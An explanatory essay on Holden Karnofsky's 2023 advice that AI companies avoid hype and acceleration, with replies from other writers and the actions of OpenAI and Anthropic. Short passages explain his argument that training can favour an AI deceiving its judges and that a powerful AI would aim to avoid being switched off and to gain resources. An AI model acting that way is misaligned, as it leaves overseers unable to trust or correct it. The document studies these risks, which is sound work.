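# Karnofsky's advice to AI companies to avoid hype and acceleration

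## The February 2023 post and its list of recommendations

Holden Karnofsky, co-chief executive of the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, published *What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century* on his blog, Cold Takes, in February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The post lists things that leading AI developers could do, or refrain from doing, to make a catastrophe less likely. One item asks them to avoid "unnecessary hype and acceleration of AI". Hype here means publicity that draws attention, money and talent to AI by showing off what it can do, through demonstrations, product launches and breakthrough papers. Acceleration means anything that makes very powerful AI arrive sooner, whether research, investment or pressure on rivals. Karnofsky thought the world was not ready for such AI.

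The advice on hype takes up one short section of the post. Karnofsky raises the same worry when he discusses product decisions, content restrictions and open-sourcing. At least one other recommendation, that careful companies should also succeed commercially, is in tension with the advice on hype.

### Karnofsky's position in early 2023

Karnofsky came to AI from philanthropy. He co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities with good evidence behind them, and then Open Philanthropy, which makes riskier grants. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Under the arrangement, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversaw its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money.

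The grant page also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, an OpenAI researcher. Karnofsky left the board in the autumn of 2021. According to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, he cited a potential conflict of interest because Daniela, by then his wife, was helping to start Anthropic, a competitor, with Dario.

In the first footnote of the 2023 post, Karnofsky disclosed that his wife worked at Anthropic, had worked at OpenAI, and held equity in both. A month later, in a comment under *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy to work on AI safety* (2023), he added that she was Anthropic's president and had made a legally non-binding pledge to donate 80 per cent of her equity there, but none of her OpenAI equity. It is hard to say which way these holdings would bias the advice. A general slowdown might well have cost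 the household money, while the claim that the world needs successful, careful AI companies suited Anthropic, which presented itself as one.

Karnofsky's leave of absence began on 8 March 2023. He wanted to try working directly on AI safety, starting with safety standards for AI companies, which are also among the first items on his list. He did not return as chief executive. His co-chief executive, Alexander Berger, became sole chief executive in July, as Karnofsky announced in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy* (2023).

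### The argument behind the list

The post belongs to *Implications of The Most Important Century*, Karnofsky's sequel to *The "most important century" blog post series*. In the earlier series, he argued that the 21st century could be the most important in human history, because advanced AI could speed up science and technology enough to bring a deeply unfamiliar future within decades. He also argued that humanity was unprepared for this. The sequel discusses what particular groups could do about it, and the post on AI companies comes after several essays on how AI could go wrong.

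Karnofsky calls the technology in question transformative AI. *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* defines it as "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future", and gives the Industrial Revolution as the most recent event on that scale. This definition is loose because it describes the size of the effect without specifying the kind of AI. To be more concrete, Karnofsky focused on a system, or collection of systems, that could do all the human work needed to advance science and technology. Such AI would not have to match people at everything. If it could also find better and cheaper ways to make more of itself, progress would no longer depend on the limited supply of human minds.

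The danger that concerned him most was misalignment, in which an AI system ends up with aims that its developers did not intend. Karnofsky's *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* explains how this could happen even if nobody meant harm. Developers train AI largely by trial and error. The system gives an answer, a human judge marks it good or bad, and training makes approved kinds of answer more likely. But a judge with a mistaken belief may mark down a true answer and approve a false one. A system that works out what the judge will accept scores as well as an honest system when the judge is right and better when the judge is wrong, so over many rounds training unintentionally favours deception.

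In this argument, a system can have an aim without having desires. A chess program aims at checkmate in the sense that it picks moves that fit a plan for reaching it. Karnofsky also argued that almost any ambitious aim is easier to achieve for a system that people cannot switch off and that controls more resources, so a sufficiently powerful system with unintended aims would be dangerous more or less regardless of what they were.

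Karnofsky used "major AI companies" to mean those that are advancing the state of the art, or that could play a major role in how very powerful AI ends up being used. People in the field now usually call these frontier companies, the frontier being the most capable AI systems at a given time. He thought his recommendations were possible to follow. For every measure he discussed, he wrote, he could name more than one company that had made a serious effort beyond what profit alone would call for, though he chose not to name them.

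### Alignment research, security and standards

The list begins with measures that Karnofsky had recommended in earlier essays. He wanted companies to prioritize alignment research, the technical work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend for them, by hiring for safety teams, giving those teams real power, and encouraging the company's best and most flexible researchers to join them. He also wanted companies to work with outside safety researchers. He expected this to be awkward to arrange, but thought a company that cared enough would find a way.

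Karnofsky based his case for strong security on a distinction between cautious developers, who take the risk of misaligned AI seriously, and incautious actors, who want to deploy AI for their own gain and give little thought to the danger for everyone else. Ideally, the cautious developers would together hold the more powerful systems, which would give them time to work on safety. They would lose this advantage if incautious actors stole a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves, because anyone with the weights has most of what is needed to run the model. Protecting data from a well-resourced state or criminal group is extremely difficult, and Karnofsky thought that adequate defences could take years to build. He therefore advised companies to go beyond ordinary commercial security early on, and to employ some people purely to experiment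 with more exotic measures that might become necessary later.

Karnofsky proposed standards under which companies would write down in advance which abilities would make an AI system dangerous and what they would do if they observed them. The Cold Takes version of the post sketches how such standards might spread. Leading companies would first commit not to build or deploy a system unless they could convincingly show it to be safe. Newer companies would feel some pressure to follow, because refusing would put off potential employees and investors. Governments could later write the same principles into regulation and treaties, and watch for projects that use huge amounts of computing power without reporting whether they meet the standards. Karnofsky accepted that showing a system to be safe leaves a great deal to judgment, but he still saw value in agreeing beforehand that certain kinds of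 evidence would not be good enough.

### Preparing for difficult decisions

After the section on hype, Karnofsky discussed decisions that a company might one day have to make against its own commercial interest. He doubted that an ordinary corporation could make them. Its leaders have legal duties to shareholders, who could sue if the company held back a profitable system because it posed a risk of global catastrophe. Shareholders can also replace the board, which can replace the chief executive. A company can avoid some of this pressure by incorporating as a public benefit corporation, which gives directors more freedom to weigh society's interests, or by putting a for-profit business under a non-profit's control. OpenAI was his example of the latter, and a footnote repeats the disclosure of his wife's equity there. He thought the people mattered as much as the structure, and wanted executives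 and board members who could make difficult decisions well.

He also suggested that companies discuss high-stakes situations before they arise. A company could discuss under what circumstances it would stop training more powerful models, whom it would notify if it believed it was building something dangerous, and when it would go to the government. It could also discuss whether, if it had AI that could do most of what people can do, it would use that AI for safety research or for building still more capable AI. The post leaves these questions open, but Karnofsky thought a company should know who would answer them and which experts it would consult.

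Karnofsky thought companies could use smaller decisions as practice for larger ones. They were already deciding fairly regularly whether to publish a research breakthrough, whether to release a product that might add to hype and acceleration even if it was harmless in itself, and which outside safety researchers should have access to their models. He wanted companies to have a process for such decisions, perhaps an advisory board or an internal task force, that would consider the effect on the world as well as on revenue.

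Staff and investors could make restraint very difficult. Employees who hold shares are likely to object when their company chooses not to deploy a lucrative product, and an angry employee or investor may leak sensitive information. Karnofsky advised companies to consider this when choosing employees and investors, and to tell employees early what dangerous situations might arise and how the company might respond.

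He thought that companies should also state, publicly or internally, how they would handle such situations, for example how they would decide when it had become too dangerous to keep building more powerful models. In his view, these commitments should generally be non-binding, because nobody can predict the future in enough detail to write good binding ones. A company can abandon a non-binding promise when keeping it becomes expensive, but Karnofsky claimed only that an earlier commitment could make the right decision more likely when profit and the public good conflict. He explained in his discussion of standards that people inside a company who want to deploy an unsafe system may find it hard to do so once the company has said it will not.

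### Commercial success

A careful company also has to raise money, recruit, and remain able to build cutting-edge systems. If it falls behind, others will have the most powerful AI. Karnofsky gave these needs less space than the cautionary measures because he expected companies to pursue them anyway and claimed no special insight into how to meet them. He described balancing success and caution as a sort of tightrope, with constant trade-offs between the two.

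Impressive demonstrations and papers help an AI company attract investors and researchers, so a company that gives them up entirely may lose the position that made its caution useful. The word "unnecessary" in the recommendation leaves room for publicity that a company needs to stay relevant. Karnofsky offered no rule for telling necessary hype from unnecessary hype, so the decision is left to the companies that stand to gain from hype.

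### Measures that Karnofsky was less excited about

The post ends with some practices that AI companies present as benefits to society but that Karnofsky doubted were crucial for the risks he had in mind. One is restricting how people can use a model, to keep them from producing pornography or misleading text and images. He supported some versions of this, but thought that the hype from seeing what a system can do might be more dangerous than the direct harms that the restrictions prevent.

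Another is open-sourcing, meaning releasing AI models for anyone to download, run and modify. Karnofsky thought that it could contribute to hype and acceleration and make safety standards harder to enforce. He also thought that if AI eventually became more powerful than nuclear weapons, giving everyone access as soon as possible would be the wrong goal. The two copies of the post differ in how critical they are of open-sourcing. In the copy on the forum LessWrong, dated 20 February 2023, Karnofsky mostly saw it as "negative (or at best neutral)" for the risks that concerned him most. The copy on Cold Takes, as it stood in June 2026, has the milder "I don't tend to think this is highly beneficial", and adds that it could be beneficial in other ways. Its opening summary also drops open-sourcing from the examples of measures he was less excited about. Neither copy explains the difference. Both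 include the same objections about hype and enforcement, so his overall verdict seems to have changed more than his argument.

His doubts on the subject dated back to at least 2017, when Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI. It wrote then that it disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI broadly, and that keeping some breakthroughs secure might prove important.

Karnofsky also thought that AI companies should generally not try to get governments to pay more attention to AI, although forming relationships with policymakers could be good. Sam Ward, a LessWrong commenter who agreed with almost everything else, objected to this. He argued that the technology industry's habit of keeping government at a distance had been useful against rules that would stifle harmless innovation, but was unsuited to a dangerous technology. He said that governments have at least some incentive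 to protect the public, while corporations have a long record of ignoring the harm they do to others, from the East India Company in Bengal to modern tobacco and fossil fuel firms. He also thought that better internal governance would not be wholly reliable or widely adopted. Karnofsky replied that there was some truth in this, but that premature government involvement had big downsides too.

Karnofsky gave his reasons in *How major governments can help with the most important century*, published on 24 February 2023. He argued that people still knew very little about what the key situations would look like, and that governments find it harder than companies to get rid of rules that no longer make sense. He also feared that governments were too attached to the "competition frame", the view that what matters most is who builds powerful AI first. He thought too few people in government held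 the "caution frame", the view that the main danger is a rush that leaves everyone worse off. A government that began to take AI seriously might therefore respond by racing. He also thought individuals can predict how their actions will affect a company much better than how they will affect a government.

His requests of governments in the meantime were fairly modest. He wanted them to hire and train people who understood the risks, fund alignment research, help companies with security, and avoid ramping up research to make AI more capable. His main concrete suggestion was that they gather intelligence on the state of AI in other countries, partly to avoid racing against a threat that did not exist.

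Karnofsky's own plan for standards ends with regulation, treaties and government monitoring, so he and Ward disagreed mainly about timing. But Ward also questioned whether companies would restrain themselves without outside pressure, which is a serious concern for a list of voluntary measures. The follow-up post gives reasons to think that early government action could make things worse, but it does not show that companies will do well alone.

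Karnofsky was skeptical of companies' own accounts of their motives. When a company said a decision was for the benefit of humanity, he often asked himself, "Could this same decision be justified by just wanting to commercialize successfully?" For instance, training a model to behave as users intend and to avoid toxic language makes it easier to sell, but may do little to reduce the risk that a much more powerful system will deceive the people who train it. But he noted in a footnote that if a company takes precautions because they bring good publicity or help with recruitment, enough people must already care about the risks to make precautions worthwhile for the company, and wider concern might lead companies to take more of them.

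## Why Karnofsky advised against hype and acceleration

In the February 2023 post on Cold Takes, Karnofsky advised AI companies to avoid unnecessary hype and acceleration. As a default, he wrote, "The fewer flashy demos and breakthrough papers a lab is putting out, the better." He expected companies to depart from this at times for commercial reasons. He also admitted that the case against hype and acceleration was not clear-cut and called it his best guess.

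In this passage, Karnofsky worries that too much money entering the field could make companies race, but he does not mention that one company's demonstration could spur on another. He makes that point in his December 2022 essay *Racing through a minefield*. News of what cutting-edge systems can do, especially impressive news, could make incautious actors race harder, he wrote, and show them which abilities to aim for.

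### The caution and competition frames

Karnofsky's worry about hype starts from how people react when they learn that AI may become very powerful. In *How to make the best of the most important century?* (Cold Takes, 2021), he described two frames that he later applied to governments. In the caution frame, the worst outcome is misaligned AI, and the next worst is a fierce contest between countries or coalitions that already have extremely advanced technology. It would be better if they negotiated, and best if the world could put off irreversible steps until people had worked out together what they wanted. The case for the competition frame is that whoever develops transformative AI first, whether an authoritarian government or a company that understands the risks, may make many of the crucial decisions.

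The two frames can lead to opposite actions. Someone who trusts a company may want to speed it up, while someone worried about haste may want it to slow down. Karnofsky gave serious weight to both frames and was unsure which mattered more. The answer depended heavily on how hard alignment would be, and specialists disagreed widely about that. In an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, respondents' estimates of the chance that alignment problems would drastically worsen the future ranged from less than 5 per cent to more than 95 per cent.

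But he expected most people to favour competition for poor reasons. People find it more stirring to help the good side win than to help everyone avoid an impersonal disaster, and they are overconfident about who the good side is. Speeding up AI is also lucrative and exciting. And people fear falling behind a rival more easily than they fear misaligned AI, which sounds like science fiction.

In the Cold Takes post *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (January 2023), Karnofsky told a simplified story about how warning people about AI could backfire. You want a friend to care about the dangers of AI. The friend won't care unless they first believe that AI could be extremely powerful, so you begin there. But this point is easier to understand than the danger. The friend accepts it, misses the part about danger, and sets out to help the people or countries they like build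 powerful AI first. An impressive product demonstration could have the same effect on millions of people, since it makes the power of AI obvious without explaining the danger.

Karnofsky said he had seen something like this happen in several significant cases, but felt he should not give examples, so readers cannot judge how common it is. He also recognised that one could argue that warnings about AI, including his own, had done more harm than good by attracting investment. He disagreed because he thought that without the warnings almost nobody would be working on the risks, which would be worse even if the world had more time.

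Karnofsky had tried to limit the danger of hype when he wrote his earlier series. He chose a title about a whole century partly because he expected the long time frame to be less exciting to the people he worried about most. He brought up misaligned AI before discussing how soon transformative AI might arrive, and he accepted podcast invitations but didn't seek them out. He most wanted people to spread the message that AI could harm the people who build it, which gives them less reason to hurry.

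### Racing through a minefield

The minefield essay is about what a company should do when it is close to building extremely powerful AI. Karnofsky imagined several players crossing a minefield, each hoping to stay ahead of the others. A single mine could endanger them all. A company that rushes could cause a global catastrophe, but waiting may only give someone less careful time to get there first.

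Karnofsky illustrated the pressure with two companies. Each would love to move slowly but worries that the other will overtake it and take less care, so both hurry. He suggested that they might agree to share safety information, or even merge, though they would have to avoid breaking antitrust law. In 2025 he argued that the actual race was not a coordination problem of this kind.

News of a breakthrough intensifies the race between AI companies, because it gives each one reason to think its rivals are further along than it had assumed. Karnofsky wanted companies to share safety techniques widely, but to be selective about sharing demonstrations of how powerful and dangerous their systems were. He accepted that the categories could blur. The same demonstration might persuade one developer to slow down and another to copy it.

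Karnofsky still wanted careful developers to keep building AI, fast enough that nobody could overpower them but slowly enough to avoid causing a disaster themselves. He found the situation nerve-wracking even if making a system safe took only about 10 per cent more effort, because so many developers might skip that effort.

### Why more time would help

Karnofsky gave three reasons in the February post for wanting the world to take longer to develop transformative AI. He hoped general understanding of the risks would grow. He thought alignment research, safety standards and strong security were at very early stages. And he feared that if too much money poured in too fast, many companies would race ahead with little regard for the dangers.

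Karnofsky argued that hype makes catastrophe more likely by speeding up AI development. A striking demonstration attracts investors and talented people to AI. Some of them join careful companies, but others fund or found companies that care less about safety. With more money and people, the field reaches transformative AI sooner, leaving researchers less time to learn how to control it. A company cannot answer this objection by showing that its new chatbot is harmless, because even a harmless chatbot can attract money and people to the field.

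### The objections Karnofsky answered

Some people told Karnofsky that it was too late to avoid hype because AI was already getting so much attention and investment. He replied that people in the middle of a media cycle forget how quickly the public moves on. He also argued that AI still could not do many things, which left room for many more sensations, and that investment could still grow a lot. If he was right, a company could still make a difference by not adding to the hype.

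Karnofsky disagreed with those who argued that hype helps society understand what is coming. He thought it gave people a skewed picture, for the reason given in the story about the friend. He was not counting on visible misbehaviour by AI systems to correct this, because developers might appear to fix the misbehaviour while leaving the underlying problem in place, and people would then relax. He also doubted that society could adapt to the risks as they arose, because he expected change to become explosively fast once AI was powerful enough.

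He put some harder objections in a footnote. One is that someone who is fairly happy with the present balance of power between countries might fear that it will get worse, and so might prefer transformative AI to arrive before the wrong government can take the lead.

Delay could also make the transition to powerful AI much more sudden by creating what people in the field call a hardware overhang, a stock of computing power that would let AI advance or spread abruptly. Karnofsky asked readers to imagine that somebody developed an extremely powerful system tomorrow. There would be only enough computers to run a limited number of copies. If somebody developed the same system in 50 years, many people might be able to run many copies almost at once.

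He answered mainly by estimating how soon transformative AI might arrive. He thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that it would arrive within ten years, and had the impression that many people at major AI companies agreed. In 2021 he had put the chance at more than 10 per cent by 2036 and about 50 per cent by 2060. The estimate matters because a few extra years help most if time is short. Safety researchers may badly need each additional year if transformative AI is eight years away. If it is 50 years away, safety research has decades to mature whatever one company does this year, and there is also more time for computing power to accumulate and the balance of power to shift.

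This does not refute the arguments for speed. Even with a 10 per cent chance of early arrival, later arrival could be much more likely, and those arguments could be stronger in that case. Karnofsky's conclusion holds only if the early scenario is dangerous enough to deserve more weight than its probability alone would justify. He evidently believed it was, and called the possibility very scary.

The last objection in the footnote is that a company might be right to accelerate AI if doing so made the company more likely to succeed. Karnofsky called this a valid consideration and did not try to rebut it. It was one reason he described the decisions as tricky trade-offs.

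### OpenAI's case for gradual release

Four days after Karnofsky's post, OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), a strategy that relied on the kind of public learning he doubted. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, was the company's term for AI systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI argued that it should release successively more powerful systems and learn from their use. It said a gradual transition would let people experience the benefits and problems, and give governments time to regulate while the stakes were still relatively low. If developers kept everything private until the end of development, it argued, society might have only one chance to get the transition right.

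OpenAI also said that safety and capability often had to advance together, because its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that many people at the company thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. He argued that an early arrival would leave less unused computing power (an "overhang") to drive a sudden jump, and that developers might find it easier to coordinate.

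The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) that the argument for gradual release does not justify going as fast as possible. A company that wanted society to adjust would release one system, wait until people had adapted and researchers had studied it, and then release the next.

Alexander then tried to make a stronger case for OpenAI. Suppose that careful developers are two years ahead of careless ones. They can use that lead to slow down now, while safety researchers have only weak systems to study, or later, when the systems are much more like the dangerous ones. Two years of research would probably be more useful later, so they should save their lead until then. Fast progress now might also use up the easy improvements in algorithms, leaving later progress to depend on expensive computers that take time to build and are hard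 to hide. And it might cause an early, limited disaster that alarmed the world while there was still time to respond.

He remained skeptical. The plan works only if a company can keep its lead, and he thought earlier leads had quickly disappeared. The safety researchers he had spoken to already had more than enough to study in existing systems. The plan also requires companies that have raced for years to become cautious at the critical moment, when their products are most valuable. OpenAI had said it would significantly alter its plans if the harms of deployment, including a faster and less safe race, came to outweigh the benefits. But it did not specify what evidence would show that this had happened.

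### Christiano's case for sharing what AI can do

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped start a project to test AI systems for dangerous abilities, argued later in 2023 that people should share more information about what language models can and cannot do. He meant test results and descriptions of the strengths and weaknesses of models and agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task in several steps. He accepted that this information might attract investment, but thought ignorance was more dangerous, because developers who underestimate their systems will not protect them well enough and governments are unlikely to act until they know what AI can do.

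Christiano also thought the harm from acceleration was smaller than many people feared. Those most eager to build AI were already pushing hard and running short of computing power and trained researchers. They also knew the systems well, so published results would mostly inform outsiders. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times the harms.

Christiano also made a version of the overhang argument. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they were spending only millions on agents, a little extra investment later could produce a sudden jump in what AI could do, so it might be better to make the easy improvements early. He guessed that if better agents brought AI progress forward by one day, slower progress later would recover about half a day. He also guessed that a day when AI was very powerful would be worth about twice as much for safety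 as a day in 2023, so the loss and gain would cancel out. But he considered anything from zero to 0.9 days a reasonable estimate of the time recovered, so improving agents early could be either a net loss or a net gain for safety.

The argument does not apply to all progress. Christiano noted that speeding up everything by a day must bring powerful AI exactly one day closer, and he thought that speeding up computing hardware by a day would bring it more than a day closer. He still considered higher investment in AI harmful, but much less so than others did. He and Karnofsky therefore disagreed more about the size of the harm than about whether it existed. They were also discussing somewhat different things, since a careful report on a model's failures differs from a flashy demo, and Karnofsky wanted developers to measure and demonstrate dangers.

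A safety test can become publicity. One commenter worried that companies might compete to do best on the tests from Christiano's project to prove that they had the most capable model. The commenter suggested publishing only the best result on each task, without naming the model. Governments would then learn what AI could do, but no company would have a score to advertise. Another commenter replied that the project had already done something similar by reporting how many agents completed each task.

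### Grace's case for slowing down

Some people wanted to go further than Karnofsky. Two months before his post, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people worried about AI should consider actively slowing it down, as well as avoid speeding it up. She rejected the idea that a valuable technology is bound to arrive as fast as possible, since concerns about safety or ethics had greatly slowed technologies such as nuclear energy, geoengineering and human cloning. One measure she listed was for AI companies to publish less research that would help other companies.

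Grace also questioned whether AI developers were really in an arms race. In her simplest model, two players each decide whether to build a weapon at a cost of one unit. A player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. Each is then better off building, whatever the other does. But suppose that if anyone builds, there is a 50 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which both lose ten units. The average payoffs for one player become:

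| | The other player builds | The other player holds back |
|---|---:|---:|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Hold back | −10 | 0 |

Each player should now do whatever the other does. With the same costs and prizes, a player should always build if the chance of catastrophe is below 45 per cent, and never build if it is above 90 per cent. Between those figures, each player's decision depends on what it expects the other to do. Hype can then do harm even if it reveals no technical secrets, because a company that shows off its progress gives its rival a reason to expect it to build.

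Grace built a more complicated model in which half of one side's safety work also helps the other. Under one set of assumptions, a developer should put everything into safety even though its opponent is racing and will certainly win, because that work also makes the opponent's AI safer. She stressed that such models were flawed and that she had made up the numbers. She used the models to show that racing is not obviously the right response to a racing opponent.

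She thought that even a short delay could be valuable. Safety research would continue, relations between countries might improve, and public opinion could change quickly, as it did at the start of the Covid pandemic in February 2020. She took seriously the arguments that speed might make progress smoother or leave more time for research on advanced systems, but she knew of no decisive analysis and thought these considerations could favor either speed or delay.

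Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that slowing down would increase overhangs and would probably burden the most safety-conscious developers. If the public demanded limits on companies building AGI, for example, the rules might apply to companies with safety teams but not to those that claimed to be making only powerful tools. Karnofsky's advice is even more likely to burden careful developers, because it is voluntary. The companies that follow it are likely to be those that already care about safety, and they give up publicity that less careful rivals can still use.

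### An illustrative decision

An example with invented numbers shows how these disagreements could affect a company's choice. Suppose a careful lab has a model with a new ability, which it can show now or keep private until a product launch in six months. Safety researchers around the world do 500 researcher-years of work each year. Showing the ability now would bring the lab an extra $100 million, of which it would spend 10 per cent on safety. At $500,000 per researcher-year, that $10 million would pay for 20 researcher-years.

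The demonstration also makes a rival hurry, so that transformative AI arrives one month sooner. The world loses a month of safety work, or about 42 researcher-years, and the lab should wait. But the answer changes if the rival gains less time:

| How much sooner transformative AI arrives | Safety work lost (researcher-years) | Safety work funded (researcher-years) | Net effect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
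| One month | 42 | 20 | −22 |
| 15 days | about 20 | 20 | about 0 |
| One week | 10 | 20 | +10 |

With the funding fixed, the decision depends mainly on how much time the demonstration loses. The lab can ask investors how much they would contribute, but it cannot observe what its rival would have done without the demonstration. If the rival was about to discover the ability anyway, showing it loses almost no time. Christiano's guesses about overhang could also reverse the result. If half of the lost month is regained later, and later time is worth twice as much, there is no net loss and the lab should show the ability.

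The example leaves out the other $90 million, much of which the lab would probably spend on more capable models. If that spending brought transformative AI one more week closer, it would eliminate almost all of the benefit in the table's most favourable case.

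## What AI companies did in 2023 and 2024

In March 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote that they worried about accelerating AI and described steps they had taken because of that worry. It is much harder to show that these steps slowed the field. Some of them came before Karnofsky's post, so it cannot have prompted them.

### ChatGPT and the response from Google and Microsoft

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", with little publicity. Many of OpenAI's customers were already using GPT-3.5, the kind of model that ChatGPT ran on. ChatGPT was new mainly because it let anyone talk to such a model on a web page. More than a million people signed up within five days.

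Google's management declared a "code red", and the company set up a "green lane", a faster internal review for releasing AI products. Google had its own conversational model, LaMDA, but had been reluctant to release it publicly. On 6 February 2023 it announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on a version of LaMDA. The next day Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, presented a version of its search engine Bing with a chatbot that used OpenAI's technology. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in an interview that he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance.

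Both companies' chatbots soon embarrassed them. Bard made a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope in a Google advertisement, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bing's chatbot told a journalist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, and Microsoft then limited the length of conversations.

The companies' response to ChatGPT looks a lot like the race Karnofsky had warned about in his minefield essay, but the clearest change was that they released models they already had. The excitement also attracted money and researchers, which probably brought more powerful AI closer, though nobody can know how much of that would have happened without ChatGPT. The launch also complicates Karnofsky's advice about flashy demos, because OpenAI had not presented ChatGPT as one and users did most of the publicity.

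### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, about three weeks after Karnofsky's post. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a document about the model's risks, has a section called "Acceleration". In it, OpenAI said it was particularly concerned that racing could lower safety standards, spread bad norms and make advanced AI arrive sooner. A footnote quotes the company's charter, in which OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead.

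OpenAI recruited people with good track records in forecasting competitions to predict how changes to the launch's timing, communications strategy and sales method might affect this risk. Acceleration is difficult to measure directly, so the forecasters considered concrete indicators of it. They predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, including waiting a further six months and launching more quietly than OpenAI had launched GPT-3, an earlier model.

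The card does not list the indicators or give the size of the predicted effects, so it is unclear whether the forecasters thought a six-month delay would slow the race substantially or hardly at all. OpenAI also did not report that the forecasters had recommended a delay. It had asked them what would reduce acceleration, which is only one of the things a company would have to consider. OpenAI called its approach experimental and said it was working on more reliable estimates.

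Drawing on lessons from recent launches, OpenAI also cautioned that quiet communications might do little to prevent acceleration when a product gave people easy access to a new ability. The description fits ChatGPT, though OpenAI did not name it here. If a product is useful enough to attract attention without publicity, a company that wants to avoid hype may have to delay it or restrict access to it.

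OpenAI also studied how GPT-4 might affect international stability and concluded that the most likely effect was increased demand for competing products in other countries. It found many other factors that could speed up AI, including government innovation policies, informal alliances between states, and scientists sharing practical know-how. A quieter launch would do little to reduce two other effects OpenAI described in the card. It expected GPT-4 to speed up the development of new applications, and it thought AI might plausibly accelerate technology in general, especially the development of better AI.

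OpenAI said acceleration risk was one reason it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch. Another version of the card says eight months. OpenAI had other reasons to do this work, so it is unclear how much of the delay was due to fear of a race.

OpenAI does not seem to have followed the forecasters' suggestion of a quieter launch. On the day of the release, its president, Greg Brockman, gave a livestreamed demonstration of GPT-4 turning a photograph of a hand-drawn sketch into a working website, and paying ChatGPT users could try the model. OpenAI described the launch as a balance between limiting risk, allowing beneficial uses and learning from deployment, which fits its February case for gradual release. It evidently shared much of Karnofsky's concern about racing, but gave more weight to the benefits of releasing its models.

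### Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude

Anthropic had already made a decision closer to what Karnofsky would recommend. According to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which came out six days before GPT-4, the company trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research rather than release it to the public. Anthropic also generally did not publish capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI better at any sort of task, because it did not want to speed up that progress. It tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier abilities, even when it did not publish how they worked.

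This is similar to Karnofsky's advice about demos and breakthrough papers, but the decision about Claude came months earlier. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had also said on a podcast in 2022 that he didn't think Anthropic should be trying to "ramp up excitement or hype about giant models".

The restriction on publishing did not cover all research that might speed up AI. Anthropic had a separate category for research on making AI more helpful, honest and harmless. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of the training by human judges that Karnofsky thought could favour deception. Anthropic acknowledged that such methods were often economically valuable and that people in AI safety debated whether this one counted as safety research. It argued that the method had made later safety work possible, and that companies might invest more in safety if safety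 work also improved their products. But the method, which OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT, can also attract customers and investors by making a chatbot more pleasant to use.

Anthropic's strategy also required it to keep building powerful models. It argued that some dangers might appear only in systems close to human level, and that some safety techniques worked only on large models. In its view, careful researchers who fell too far behind could not study the systems that mattered most. But Anthropic said it had to make every effort to keep safety-motivated research from accelerating the deployment of dangerous technology. It called this a difficult trade-off and did not say how far behind other companies it was willing to be.

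By March 2023 Anthropic had begun to deploy Claude. It said it did so because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Some readers noticed that this wording suggests a gap remained, so Claude may have been ahead of anything the public could use.

Amodei later explained the decision more directly on a podcast with the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath. According to NDTV, he said Anthropic had held Claude back because it feared an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely. He added that a couple of other companies could also see how powerful the models were. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reports that he thought Anthropic had lost the lead in consumer AI by holding Claude back. His account flatters his own company, but it agrees with what Anthropic wrote in 2023, and ChatGPT's success makes the loss plausible.

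Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude may have postponed the race by a few months, and by about half a year at most, since ChatGPT came out about that long after Claude finished training. Karnofsky thought extra months could be valuable if powerful AI was close, so the delay might have been worthwhile. But it may also have been less effective than it appeared. One critic guessed, with only about 30 per cent confidence, that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT partly because someone there had seen or heard about Claude. There is little public evidence for this, but a company can put pressure on its rivals without releasing anything if they learn what it has built.

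### *Decoding Intentions* and the OpenAI board

In October 2023, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner discussed the delay of Claude in *Decoding Intentions*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Toner was CSET's director of strategy and had been on OpenAI's board since 2021, the year Karnofsky left it.

The paper is mainly about how governments can show one another what they intend to do with AI. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner were interested in costly signals, which are statements or actions that cost the sender something if it fails to follow through. They described four kinds:

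| Kind of signal | How the sender pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Loses credibility if it breaks a public promise | Publicly committing to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | Pays at the start | Building facilities to test AI |
| Instalment costs | Keeps paying in the future | Letting others verify its AI systems over a long period |
| Reducible costs | Pays at the start but can recover some of the cost | Investing in models that are easier to interpret |

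Dewey Murdick, who ran CSET, explained the idea to Axios (2023). He said there is a problem if a company says "Trust me" and loses nothing by breaking its word. A company that would lose something is easier to believe.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner classed Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude as an instalment cost. In their view, the company gave up possible future revenue to show that it would avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have caused. They thought it wanted to encourage responsible norms in the industry rather than win a larger share of the market later.

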